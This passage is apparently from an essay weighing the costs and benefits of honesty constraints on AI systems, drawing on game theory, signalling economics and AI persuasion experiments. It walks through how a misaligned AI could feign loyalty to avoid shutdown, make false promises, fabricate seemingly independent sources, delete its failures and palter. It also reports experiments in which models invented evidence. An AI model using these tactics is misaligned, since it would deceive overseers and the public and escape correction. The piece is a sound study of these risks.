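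An exception for hostile parties would go further by letting an AI deceive those who are trying to deceive or harm its principals. Carlsmith's discussion of competition supports this exception. He argues that restraint has no point with agents who will not return cooperation whatever anyone does ("Don't cooperate with a leopard"). A misaligned AI that lies whenever lying benefits it will not become more truthful because humans are truthful to it. Similarly, Kant's householder, who packs a bag to catch a thief, does not seem to owe the thief the truth about whether the family is going away.

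The best reply is that deception aimed at a thief can also mislead others, such as neighbours who see the packed bag. An AI that is known to lie to some parties also has to convince everyone else that it won't lie to them. A rule against deceiving anyone avoids this problem and may earn trust that a rule with exceptions cannot.

Supporters of an exception can answer that an honest AI can give away secrets even when it says nothing. Suppose a rival asks it each evening whether the security monitors are on. If the AI says yes when they are on and declines to answer when they are off, the rival learns from a refusal when to attack. For any question it can foresee, the AI can avoid this by declining every time, so that its refusals carry no information. But then it can never reassure or deter anyone by answering. Declining also doesn't replace an active trap like the fake server, which requires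 somebody to create a false belief.

A stronger argument for a blanket rule is that an AI allowed to lie to enemies has to decide who they are, and its rivals will try to influence that decision, for example by persuading it that a safety inspector is an impostor. OpenAI's 2026 revision addresses a similar danger with a root-level rule that models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. A model can do real damage by acting on its own guess that nothing is real, or by lying because it guesses that the person asking is an enemy.

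A partial solution is to take the decision away from the AI. A named official could authorise a particular deception against a particular target for a limited time, much as a police force approves a sting. The official might still abuse this power by naming the inspector as the enemy, but there would be someone to hold responsible. A government could go further and leave the deceiving to human officers, with honest AI doing the research and record-keeping. This would keep the AI's word reliable, but it would be too slow against a rival that can change its plans in seconds.

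The value of an exception that lets AI systems lie to a misaligned AI also depends on how much influence that AI has. If it holds one unit out of 100, a lie that takes everything it has raises humanity's share only from 99% to 100%. Meanwhile, the AI can try to win the trust of the people who hold the other 99 units, and permission to lie to the AI does not help an honest company compete for that trust. The exception is worth more if the lie stops a rival that would otherwise have grown to 9%, and much more against one that already has 40%. While misaligned AI is still weak, little is lost by barring AI systems from all deception and leaving stings to human officers. An exception becomes more attractive as the rival grows, but that is also when a mistake about who is hostile would do the most harm.

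## How deception wins trust, and what honesty can win instead

An honesty constraint disadvantages an AI most where people give power, money or support because of what they believe about the recipient. A misaligned AI could exploit this by feigning loyalty, making false promises, faking independent support or hiding its failures. An honest rival has a partial substitute for each of these tactics, but it can't gain everything that deception can.

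### Feigned loyalty

An AI can behave well until it has the authority it wants. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a "shutdown game" in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and only the AI knows which. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned AI gains 1 point by helping and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Both kinds gain 10 points for staying on and lose 10 if the human shuts them down.

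Suppose the human shuts down any AI that does not help. An unaligned AI then scores 1 − 10 = −9 if it follows its own preference, but −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps. So it helps, and the human leaves all the AIs running because the aligned and unaligned ones behave the same way. By pretending, the unaligned AI loses 2 points for acting against its preference but gains 20 for avoiding shutdown.

Outside the game, the deceiver does useful work for a while and gets a position it can later abuse, such as control of a company's payments. An honest AI can do the same work and ask for the same position. If it is loyal, it has no bad intentions to hide, and in the shutdown game it scores 11, more than the impostor. But it may have to admit that its training could have left an undiscovered flaw, while an impostor can swear that its aims are exactly the board's. A board that rewards confidence will then promote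 the impostor.

### False promises to allies

A false promise is even easier to make, because it requires no useful work. Suppose an AI wants several firms to back it in a dispute, and all it can offer them is a contract worth 6. Each firm wants at least 3 for its support. An honest AI can split the contract between two firms, while a deceiver can promise the whole contract to each of twenty. It doesn't have to deliver anything until the promises fall due, and by then it may no longer need the firms.

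An honest AI can instead make a smaller promise with better security, such as part of the payment in advance. This may appeal to firms that have dealt with cheats before, but an honest AI still can't promise the same contract to two firms.

Sincerity alone doesn't make a promise valuable, either. If an honest agent doesn't follow through, its partners have little reason to prefer it to a liar. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that AI agents in simulated markets kept only about a third of the 525 promises to send one another money or products that researchers could check. Oddly, the agents kept 57% of the 58 promises in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned, but only 31.5% of the 467 in neutral emails. A broken promise need not be a lie, since an agent might forget it or run out of stock. The models, which included Claude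 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, are also no longer current.

Growing power makes promises harder to believe even when they are sincere. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws on the theory of conflict, in which a side that is getting stronger cannot bind itself to terms it will later be able to rewrite, so the weakening side has a reason to strike early. An honest AI that is becoming more capable has this problem too. Compensating its partners early helps, because they then don't need to guess how it will behave in ten years.

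### Fake supporters and missing failures

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI trying to make a busy politician distrust a longtime adviser. The AI itself accuses the adviser. Angry emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, and a think tank report with convincing graphs support the accusation. Six other sources, which all trace back to the same AI, also back it up.

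The AI's false claims are more persuasive when more people seem to be making them. Suppose the politician starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that any one source is three times as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. Six independent sources multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, which raises the probability to about 88%. If all six repeat a single source, the odds only triple, and the probability should be about 3%. With some text and access to a few channels, the AI can make one source look like six independent ones, so that the politician arrives at 88% instead of 3%.

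An honest AI can look for independent people, ask them to examine the evidence, and say which of them relied on the same data. This takes longer, and the AI can't claim the agreement of people who disagree with the evidence or haven't examined it. If an honest AI is the first to notice a real problem, it may have to present its evidence alone.

In the essay's story, the politician believes the AI partly because of its track record. The AI once warned about an infrastructure bill, the politician ignored the warning, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. An AI that keeps its own record can inflate it. Suppose two AI systems each make 100 forecasts and get 80 right. The honest one reports 80%, while the other deletes 15 of its mistakes and reports 80 out of 85, or 94%.

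An honest AI can explain its mistakes and show that it has fixed their causes, and some clients may value that more than a clean record. But it can't win a client who refuses to hire anyone with a record below 90% unless its own record improves.

A careful client can sometimes see through selective reporting. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who cannot misreport his data but can choose what to show, and a buyer who can take in only some of it. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. To do this, the buyer has to know how many items there were. If the client in the forecasting example knew that the second AI had made 100 forecasts, it would ask about the other 15.

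### Deceivers can copy honest conduct

In Christiano's argument the majority copies the minority, but the minority can also copy the majority. A misaligned AI can do anything an honest AI can do, so it can tell the truth 99 times to make people believe a lie the hundredth time. It can therefore collect much of the reward for honesty as well as the reward for lying. In the earlier example, where a reputation for honesty cut the deceiver's advantage from 1.5 to 1.25, a deceiver with the same reputation regains the full 1.5.

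Testing should make this harder, but ordinary tests help surprisingly little. Suppose that 90% of the AI systems on offer are honest and the rest are deceivers. An honest system passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a deceiver, which knows how honest systems behave, passes 90% of the time. Bayes' rule says how much a pass should change one's mind:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before × (0.99 / 0.90)

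The odds of honesty start at 9 to 1. One pass multiplies them by 1.1, which raises the probability of honesty from 90% to 90.8%. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which raises them to about 23 to 1 and the probability to about 96%.

Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are honest, and about 814 of these pass all ten tests. Of the 100 deceivers, about 35 pass all ten. A customer who picks a system with a perfect score therefore has about a 35 in 849 chance of picking a deceiver. Rejecting every system that fails even one test removes about 65 deceivers, but also about 86 honest systems.

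The ten tests also have to be independent. If a system that passes one of them always passes the rest, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 90.8%. This is a risk with deceptive AI, since a system that has worked out what testers look for can use that knowledge in every test.

A test that both kinds of AI pass equally often gives no evidence of which kind an AI is, even if it is repeated many times. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example. A doctor knows that a risky treatment will help 40% of patients and has an AI report which ones. The doctor gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each patient treated wrongly. The AI sees a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does.

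An honest AI reports this, and the doctor treats exactly the right patients, for an average payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches everything the doctor can check. The doctor treats the whole larger group, for an average payoff of −0.6, which is worse than treating nobody.

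Fudenberg and Liang's remedy limits how many cases the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment and the AI is given a single trait that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. This protects the doctor from a misaligned AI, but it also removes most of the influence an honest AI could have used well.

A test that deceivers usually fail is much better. If an honest system passes 99% of the time and a deceiver only 10%, a single pass raises the probability of honesty from 90% to 98.9%. Ten passes of the weaker test would raise it by less.

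### Claims that others can check

Honesty is checkable when others can confirm it, which prevents a deceiver from passing for honest. The simplest case is a claim backed by proof. A misaligned AI can also offer proof when the truth suits it, but it can't produce genuine proof of a false claim. If customers expect proof, a dishonest seller has to match the honest seller's product as well as its claims.

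When claims can be proved, people can also draw conclusions from what is left unsaid. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in each box. The buyer can count them later, and the seller will not lie about the number but may leave it out. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

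Economists call this result unravelling, because the best sellers disclose first and the rest follow in order of quality. Suppose sellers have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. If none of them revealed their scores, buyers would expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal theirs. The average among the rest is then 2, so sellers with a 3 reveal theirs, and then those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by revealing their scores, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Milgrom reached the same conclusion in the same year, for buyers who can tell when a salesman is withholding information.

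Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, but his argument extends to liars where buyers can check claims without effort or expense. An honest seller would back its claim with a warranty, so buyers would treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing. In the forecasting example, the AI that deleted its mistakes could still claim 94%, but it could not show a complete log that an auditor had kept from the start. Its clients would assume the worst and give the work to the honest AI, which claimed 80%.

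Even where nobody can check quality directly, a seller can offer a guarantee against some visible consequence of poor quality. Grossman's example is a car, whose construction is hard to judge but whose breakdowns are obvious. An AI supplier could similarly put up a bond of 10 that it forfeits if an investigator finds that its system has lied. Suppose the contract is worth 3, an honest supplier has a 1% chance of wrongly losing the bond, and a deceiver has a 50% chance of being caught. The honest supplier expects to make 2.9, and the deceiver expects to lose 2. (The bond does nothing to deter an AI that expects to seize power before anyone investigates.)

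People seem to be worse at interpreting silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game much like the one with quality scores. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or kept quiet, and the other player guessed it. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence was the better choice for them, because the guessers were not suspicious enough of it and guessed too high.

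Over 45 rounds, players reached the predicted outcome only when they learned the true number after every round. Showing other players, late in the experiment, how often people revealed each number overall was not enough. An AI's clients may rarely get such prompt feedback, because they could take years to discover what it left out. A deceiver could therefore profit from silence for a long time.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive, or if the other side can't tell whether the silent party knows anything. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews both problems and adds a case in which only the seller knows how old its information is. The difference in value between two neighbouring ages shrinks as information gets older, so if certification costs anything, sellers with stale information will not pay for it. Safety audits might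 work the same way. A developer with a week-old audit has good reason to certify the date, but a developer with an eleven-month-old audit gains almost nothing by proving that it is not a year old.

Distrusting systems that stay silent can hurt honest ones too. A hospital's AI may have an excellent record that it can't show because the files are confidential. An AI selling a house gains nothing by proving the lowest price its client would accept, because the buyer will then offer only that. Honest systems therefore need ways to prove one fact without revealing everything else, for example through an auditor who reads the hospital's files and publishes only the error rate.

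Honesty that people can check could earn more than deception. If it raises an honest unit's gains by 60%, and a deceiver can't share in this increase but gains 50% more by lying, the deceiver gains 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94, times as much as the honest unit. Lying should also add less than 50% where people can check for lies.

### Gauthier on keeping agreements

A promise is harder to check than an apple count because it concerns something that has not happened yet. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked why a self-interested agent should keep an agreement once the other side has done its part and breaking it would bring more benefit. His answer compared dispositions rather than single choices. If others can tell what kind of agent they are dealing with, they will make agreements only with agents that keep them. An agent that would break agreements whenever it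 benefited from doing so never gets those offers, and may do worse overall.

Whether agents do better by keeping agreements or breaking them depends on how well they can read each other. Take the payoffs from the earlier example of moral AI: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to 0 when one side exploits the other. Suppose that 90% of agents keep agreements and the rest break them. When two keepers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 90% of the time, and otherwise both defect. If keepers mistake a breaker for another keeper only 10% of the time, they average 2.6 and breakers average 1.4. If they make this mistake 90% of the time, keepers average 2.5 and breakers 4.2. The two groups do equally well when keepers are fooled about 44% of the time.

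Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guesswork but not with certainty. In the example, that much insight is enough. But an AI may be much better than a person at hiding its intentions, and in that case 44% is not a comfortable margin.

AI systems' intentions could also be easier to read than people's. Simple software agents can show each other their source code, though reading an AI model's intentions from its internal numbers is much harder. One suggestion in the online discussion *Honorable AI* is that an honourable AI, meaning one that would keep its promises even in extreme situations, might be easier to make or identify than an honourable human. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators make commitments based on their values. It lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have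 principles.

If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* is more pessimistic. An AI may look for new information because it is useful, without feeling curiosity as humans do. Similarly, it could keep its promises without any sense of honour, for as long as that served its aims, and stop when it no longer did. Such an AI would be Gauthier's agreement-breaker, and a long record of kept promises would not expose it.

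An honesty constraint doesn't guarantee Gauthier's kind of reliability either. An AI that sincerely promises to deliver in June and changes its mind in May breaks a promise without lying. To get the offers Gauthier describes, it must also be disposed to keep its word, and others must have reason to think it is. A published rule is some evidence. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's guidance for Claude that rules out even white lies and says honesty is not formally a hard constraint but should work much like one. A partner would still want to know how closely the model follows the guidance and whether anything similar covers its promises.

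### Deals with a misaligned AI

Humans face the same problem when they want an AI to believe them. A company that suspects its AI is misaligned, but wants to use it for safe and useful work, could offer to reward the AI later for cooperating now. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, such an AI might report security vulnerabilities or reveal the signals AI systems use to collude. The law professor Peter Salib, in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, points out that if an AI has no way to cooperate, it can only act uncooperatively.

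In 2025 people who work on AI safety discussed a "strategy-stealing argument" against such deals. It imagines a company that offers its AI shares, which it will hand over in ten years if a panel of judges decides that the AI followed instructions. A colleague asks why the company should really give up the shares, given that it controls what the AI sees and can simply show it forged contracts. The argument has four premises:

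1. For every honest deal, there is a fake one that the AI cannot tell apart from it.
2. Because the AI cannot tell them apart, it behaves the same way under both.
3. The fake deal costs the company less.
4. If a fake deal produces the same behaviour at a lower cost, the company should choose it.

The company should therefore never make an honest offer. But an AI clever enough to work this out will not believe any offer, so the fake ones fail too.

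Suppose the AI's cooperation is worth 10 to the company, the shares cost 4, and forging the contracts would cost 1. An honest deal earns the company 6, and a fake one earns it 9. The AI gives up 2 by cooperating and values the shares at 4, so it gains 2 from an honest deal and loses 2 from a fake one. Both sides prefer an honest deal to none. But the AI expects the company to forge the contracts because that earns more, so it refuses the deal and both sides get nothing.

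A binding honesty constraint defeats the fourth premise. If the company cannot make a fake offer, its best remaining option is the honest deal, and an AI that knows this can accept. The company gets 6 instead of nothing because it has given up an option nominally worth 9. Gauthier makes the same point about a person.

A rule with a penalty can have the same effect by reversing the third premise. Suppose getting caught with a fake deal would cost the company 20 in fines and lost agreements with other AI systems. The fake is worth 3 more than the honest deal, so honesty is the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 15%. Discovery could come late, perhaps when a future AI examines old records.

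The first premise is harder to remove, because a company that can forge a contract might also forge an honesty policy. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* acknowledges this but suggests that advanced models may be able to tell real internet discussions of a policy from synthetic ones. A convincing fake has to agree with everything else the AI knows, which could make it hard to produce. The AI also doesn't need to be certain, because with the figures above it gains by accepting if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be genuine.

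Forethought's draft builds on proposals by Lukas Finnveden in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Developers routinely lie to their models in safety tests, for example by giving them a fake opportunity to escape. Finnveden doesn't want to stop this, but he wants AI systems to be able to rely on what they are told in a limited set of situations. Companies would not deceive them about deals, would always tell the truth in any message containing a special "honesty string", and would compensate an AI harmed as a result of helping them.

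The draft turns this into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could use the tags that mark a statement as honest, and the company would filter the tags out of messages from anyone else. It would log every use, publish a compliance report each quarter and protect whistleblowers. These measures would give outsiders some chance of noticing a breach. However, Forethought has not worked out how the company could change the policy, which matters because the policy would not bind a company that could drop it at will.

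If the company negotiates through an honest AI, the honesty constraint has to cover the company too. Otherwise the company could give its negotiator forged documents, and the negotiator would pass them on in good faith.

Humans may also have no better reason to trust the misaligned AI to keep its side of the bargain than it has to trust them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that some minimal deals could work even with an AI whose goals vary from one situation to another. One example is paying an AI to stop deliberately underperforming on tasks whose results are easy to check. The company can then verify the AI's work, and if it pays promptly, the AI doesn't have to trust the company for ten years.

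## What a truthfulness rule costs in persuasion

A misaligned AI that feigns loyalty or invents supporters still has to get people to believe it. Its advantage over an honest AI therefore depends on how much more persuasive a speaker is when free to lie. Several large experiments in which AI models try to change people's minds allow rough estimates of f, the factor by which deception multiplies what each unit of resources gains.

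### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that was allowed to lie with one that was not. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. People whose rating fell between 25 and 75 then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the theory again. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

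The first three experiments had 2,724 participants in total and differed in the model and its instructions. In the first, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. In the second, they allowed the standard model to do the same. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even if the theory it was defending was false.

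| Model and instructions | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

(An AI model with web access checked the claims, and the researchers counted those that scored below 40 out of 100 as false.)

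When allowed to lie, GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could lower it. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after the model supplied fabricated evidence. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, though, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far.

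People did not think less of the model for lying, at least at first. In the first experiment, their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the others. They also thought the misleading model made better arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model that promoted the theory agreed with them, while the other contradicted them.

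The new beliefs were easy to reverse immediately afterward. When the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and used a second AI to rebut its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started.

### The cost depends on the facts

The truthfulness rule cut standard GPT-4o's success at promoting theories by about 60%. Its success at arguing against them fell by only about 15%, which could easily be chance. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found 91% false and 2% true. The rule therefore reduced GPT-4o's persuasiveness mainly when the facts did not support its case.

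So f depends on what the honest side is arguing for. If a deceiver promotes a false claim and an honest AI argues against it, the standard model's figures are 11.9 points for the deceiver and 11.0 for the honest AI, so f is about 1.1. If both promote the same false claim and only the deceiver may invent evidence, the figures are 11.9 and 4.6, so f is about 2.6. These are very rough estimates, because points of belief are not the same as influence. In the 100-unit example, a factor of 2.6 would raise the deceiver's share from 1% to about 2.6%.

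For the honest majority as a whole, the lower figure is often more relevant. Suppose 100 companies bid for a contract and one of them lies about its product. Most of the honest companies would lose under any rules, because someone else has a better product. The majority needs only one honest bidder with a strong case to keep the contract from the deceiver. It has no such bidder when no honest offer would satisfy the customer. For example, if patients want a cure for an incurable disease, only a dishonest seller can offer them one.

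Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points happened because the model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory. In an earlier analysis of the third experiment, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began by supporting the theory and then changed sides as it brought in accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. This implies that belief rose by about 8 points in the other conversations. A model that kept arguing for the theory while making only true statements might therefore lose about a third of its persuasive effect rather than 60%.

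A fourth experiment tested several newer models, again with permission to lie, and found no consistent advantage for truth. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception because it refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations against a theory made these posts much more accurate, while conversations in favour had little effect on them. People convinced by a lie may therefore not spread it much, which would limit what the liar gains.

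These experiments leave several questions open. Costello and colleagues tested the truthfulness rule on one model, now old, and compared the results with those from a separately recruited group. The conversations were short, and the correction came within minutes. Someone who has believed a lie for a year, and has hired or voted based on it, could be harder to correct. No one talked to the misleading model often enough to learn that it was unreliable.

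### Whether people learn to distrust a liar

Repeated contact seems to weaken deception, at least when people can sometimes spot it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, rewarded people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

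People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. They got 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, with scores of 78.0% and 62.4%. In a second study, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek helped them and 57.8% when it misled them.

Claude lowered scores by 15.1 points through deceptive persuasion and raised them by 12.2 through truthful persuasion, but deception had more answers to change because most people were already right. Without Claude, about 30 of every 100 answers would have been wrong, and truthful persuasion corrected 12 of these, or about 40%. Deceptive persuasion spoiled 15 of the roughly 70 answers that would have been right, or about 22%. For DeepSeek the corresponding figures are about 34% and 23%. Truthful persuasion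 was more effective by this measure, although people with the right answer may simply have been surer of it.

Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success at arguing for right ones did not fall significantly. Quiz takers who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. An AI that people had caught deceiving them therefore lost some of its influence even when it later told the truth. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but human persuaders did not.

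A liar may lose nothing if people cannot catch it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions about physics, probability and logic and had them discuss five of these with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

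When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues consider the two advisers equally persuasive. The results probably differ from the quiz because people taking the quiz often knew the answer already. In a preliminary test of Jones and colleagues' questions, only about half the answers were right, so their participants had little knowledge to check the adviser against.

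Because of feedback, an adviser that always lied was less than a third as successful as an honest one. A clever deceiver would lie less often. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, an adviser that had been right half the time moved people's confidence 14 points less than one that had always been right, but the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how often they won people over. An AI that lies once in a hundred conversations would presumably lose much less persuasiveness.

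A good record also gave participants little reason to rely more on the honest adviser, because they relied heavily on the AI from the beginning. Evidence of errors, however, made them rely on it less. In this setting, honesty mostly preserved the trust the AI already had. This weakens the hope that a reputation for honesty will raise an AI's gains, though people might begin with less trust once deceptive AI is common.

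Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success. An honest AI can praise a question only if the question is good. If flattery causes the success, a rule against white lies makes an AI less persuasive by more than you would expect from such trivial lies.

### Running out of true claims

Conspiracy theories are an extreme case because nearly all of them are false. On most political questions, both sides have some true arguments, and the number of claims a speaker makes seems to matter more than whether it is allowed to lie. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain and then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

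Models were more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence than when told to use stories, moral appeals or other techniques. The instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

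Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to provide information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than the truth, but that anyone who needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

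If Rand is right, an honest AI loses only the claims it cannot replace with true ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, using 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. Removing those 6.75 claims, at 0.3 points each, would reduce the effect by about 2 points to 13.9, which makes f about 1.14. The loss would be smaller if the AI could find more true claims to make. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing whole sets of instructions, not from adding claims one at a time.

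Hackenburg and colleagues also tested lying more directly by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than when it was simply told to provide information, and if anything slightly less. This is weaker evidence against the value of lying than it sounds, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

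A study of voters, published at the same time in *Nature*, shows that telling a model to be truthful does not fully constrain it to be honest. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved people by about 10 points. The models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. They did so despite explicit instructions to remain truthful, as Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Some of the persuasion that researchers credit to truthful AI may therefore come from inaccurate claims that a stricter rule would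 remove.

The participants in that study knew the AI would try to persuade them, but a stranger on the internet might not give that warning. Still, later experiments leave little doubt that AI is now very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people with a record of changing minds, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

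The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

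Most of this advantage came from the AI's speed. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. An honest AI can write just as fast as a dishonest one, so it can copy this part of a misaligned AI's strategy in full. A person who lies without AI help would probably lose to an honest AI in a text conversation, at least where the AI has enough true things to say.

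Listeners gave speakers little credit for accuracy, however. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A deceiver that adds invented claims to its case will therefore persuade about as well per claim as an honest AI, and it will never run out of claims to make.

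When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Whether a deceiver keeps its gains therefore depends on whether people did something lasting, such as signing a contract, before their opinions drifted back.

### Misleading people with true statements

The truthfulness rule in the conspiracy experiments was weaker than a full honesty constraint. It barred GPT-4o from making false claims, but GPT-4o still argued for theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues concluded that it did so partly by paltering. It could choose suggestive facts, leave out their context and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. In the earlier analysis, even the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the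 three experiments.

An AI that may not deliberately create false beliefs would lose the remaining 4.6 points as well, because it could explain why some people believe in chemtrails but could not try to make anyone believe in them. The experiments therefore understate how much persuasive power a speaker with a false case loses by being honest. They are probably more accurate for a speaker with a true case, though none of them tested an advocate that also had to mention the best evidence against its own side.

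Banning only false statements might also leave in place the more harmful technique, paltering, which misleads people with claims that are each true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how talking to an AI assistant harmed people's decisions in a marketplace setting, before and after the assistant went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to give answers people rate highly. Before this training, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm. Afterwards, the estimated loss to the user from paltering had nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful of the four techniques measured.

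But choosing what to reveal does not always deceive. Economists study the difference with a model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses in advance what information a receiver will get, and the receiver knows what the sender chose. Suppose 30% of security products are good, and a client will buy one if the client thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The client never buys if the seller reveals nothing, and buys 30% of the time if the seller orders a perfect test and publishes the result.

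The seller can do better with a lenient test, which every good product passes and three out of seven bad ones also pass. The chance that a product which passes is good is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for the client to buy. Since 60% of products pass, the seller makes twice as many sales as it would with the perfect test. The seller has said nothing false, and the client's estimate of 50% is exactly right.

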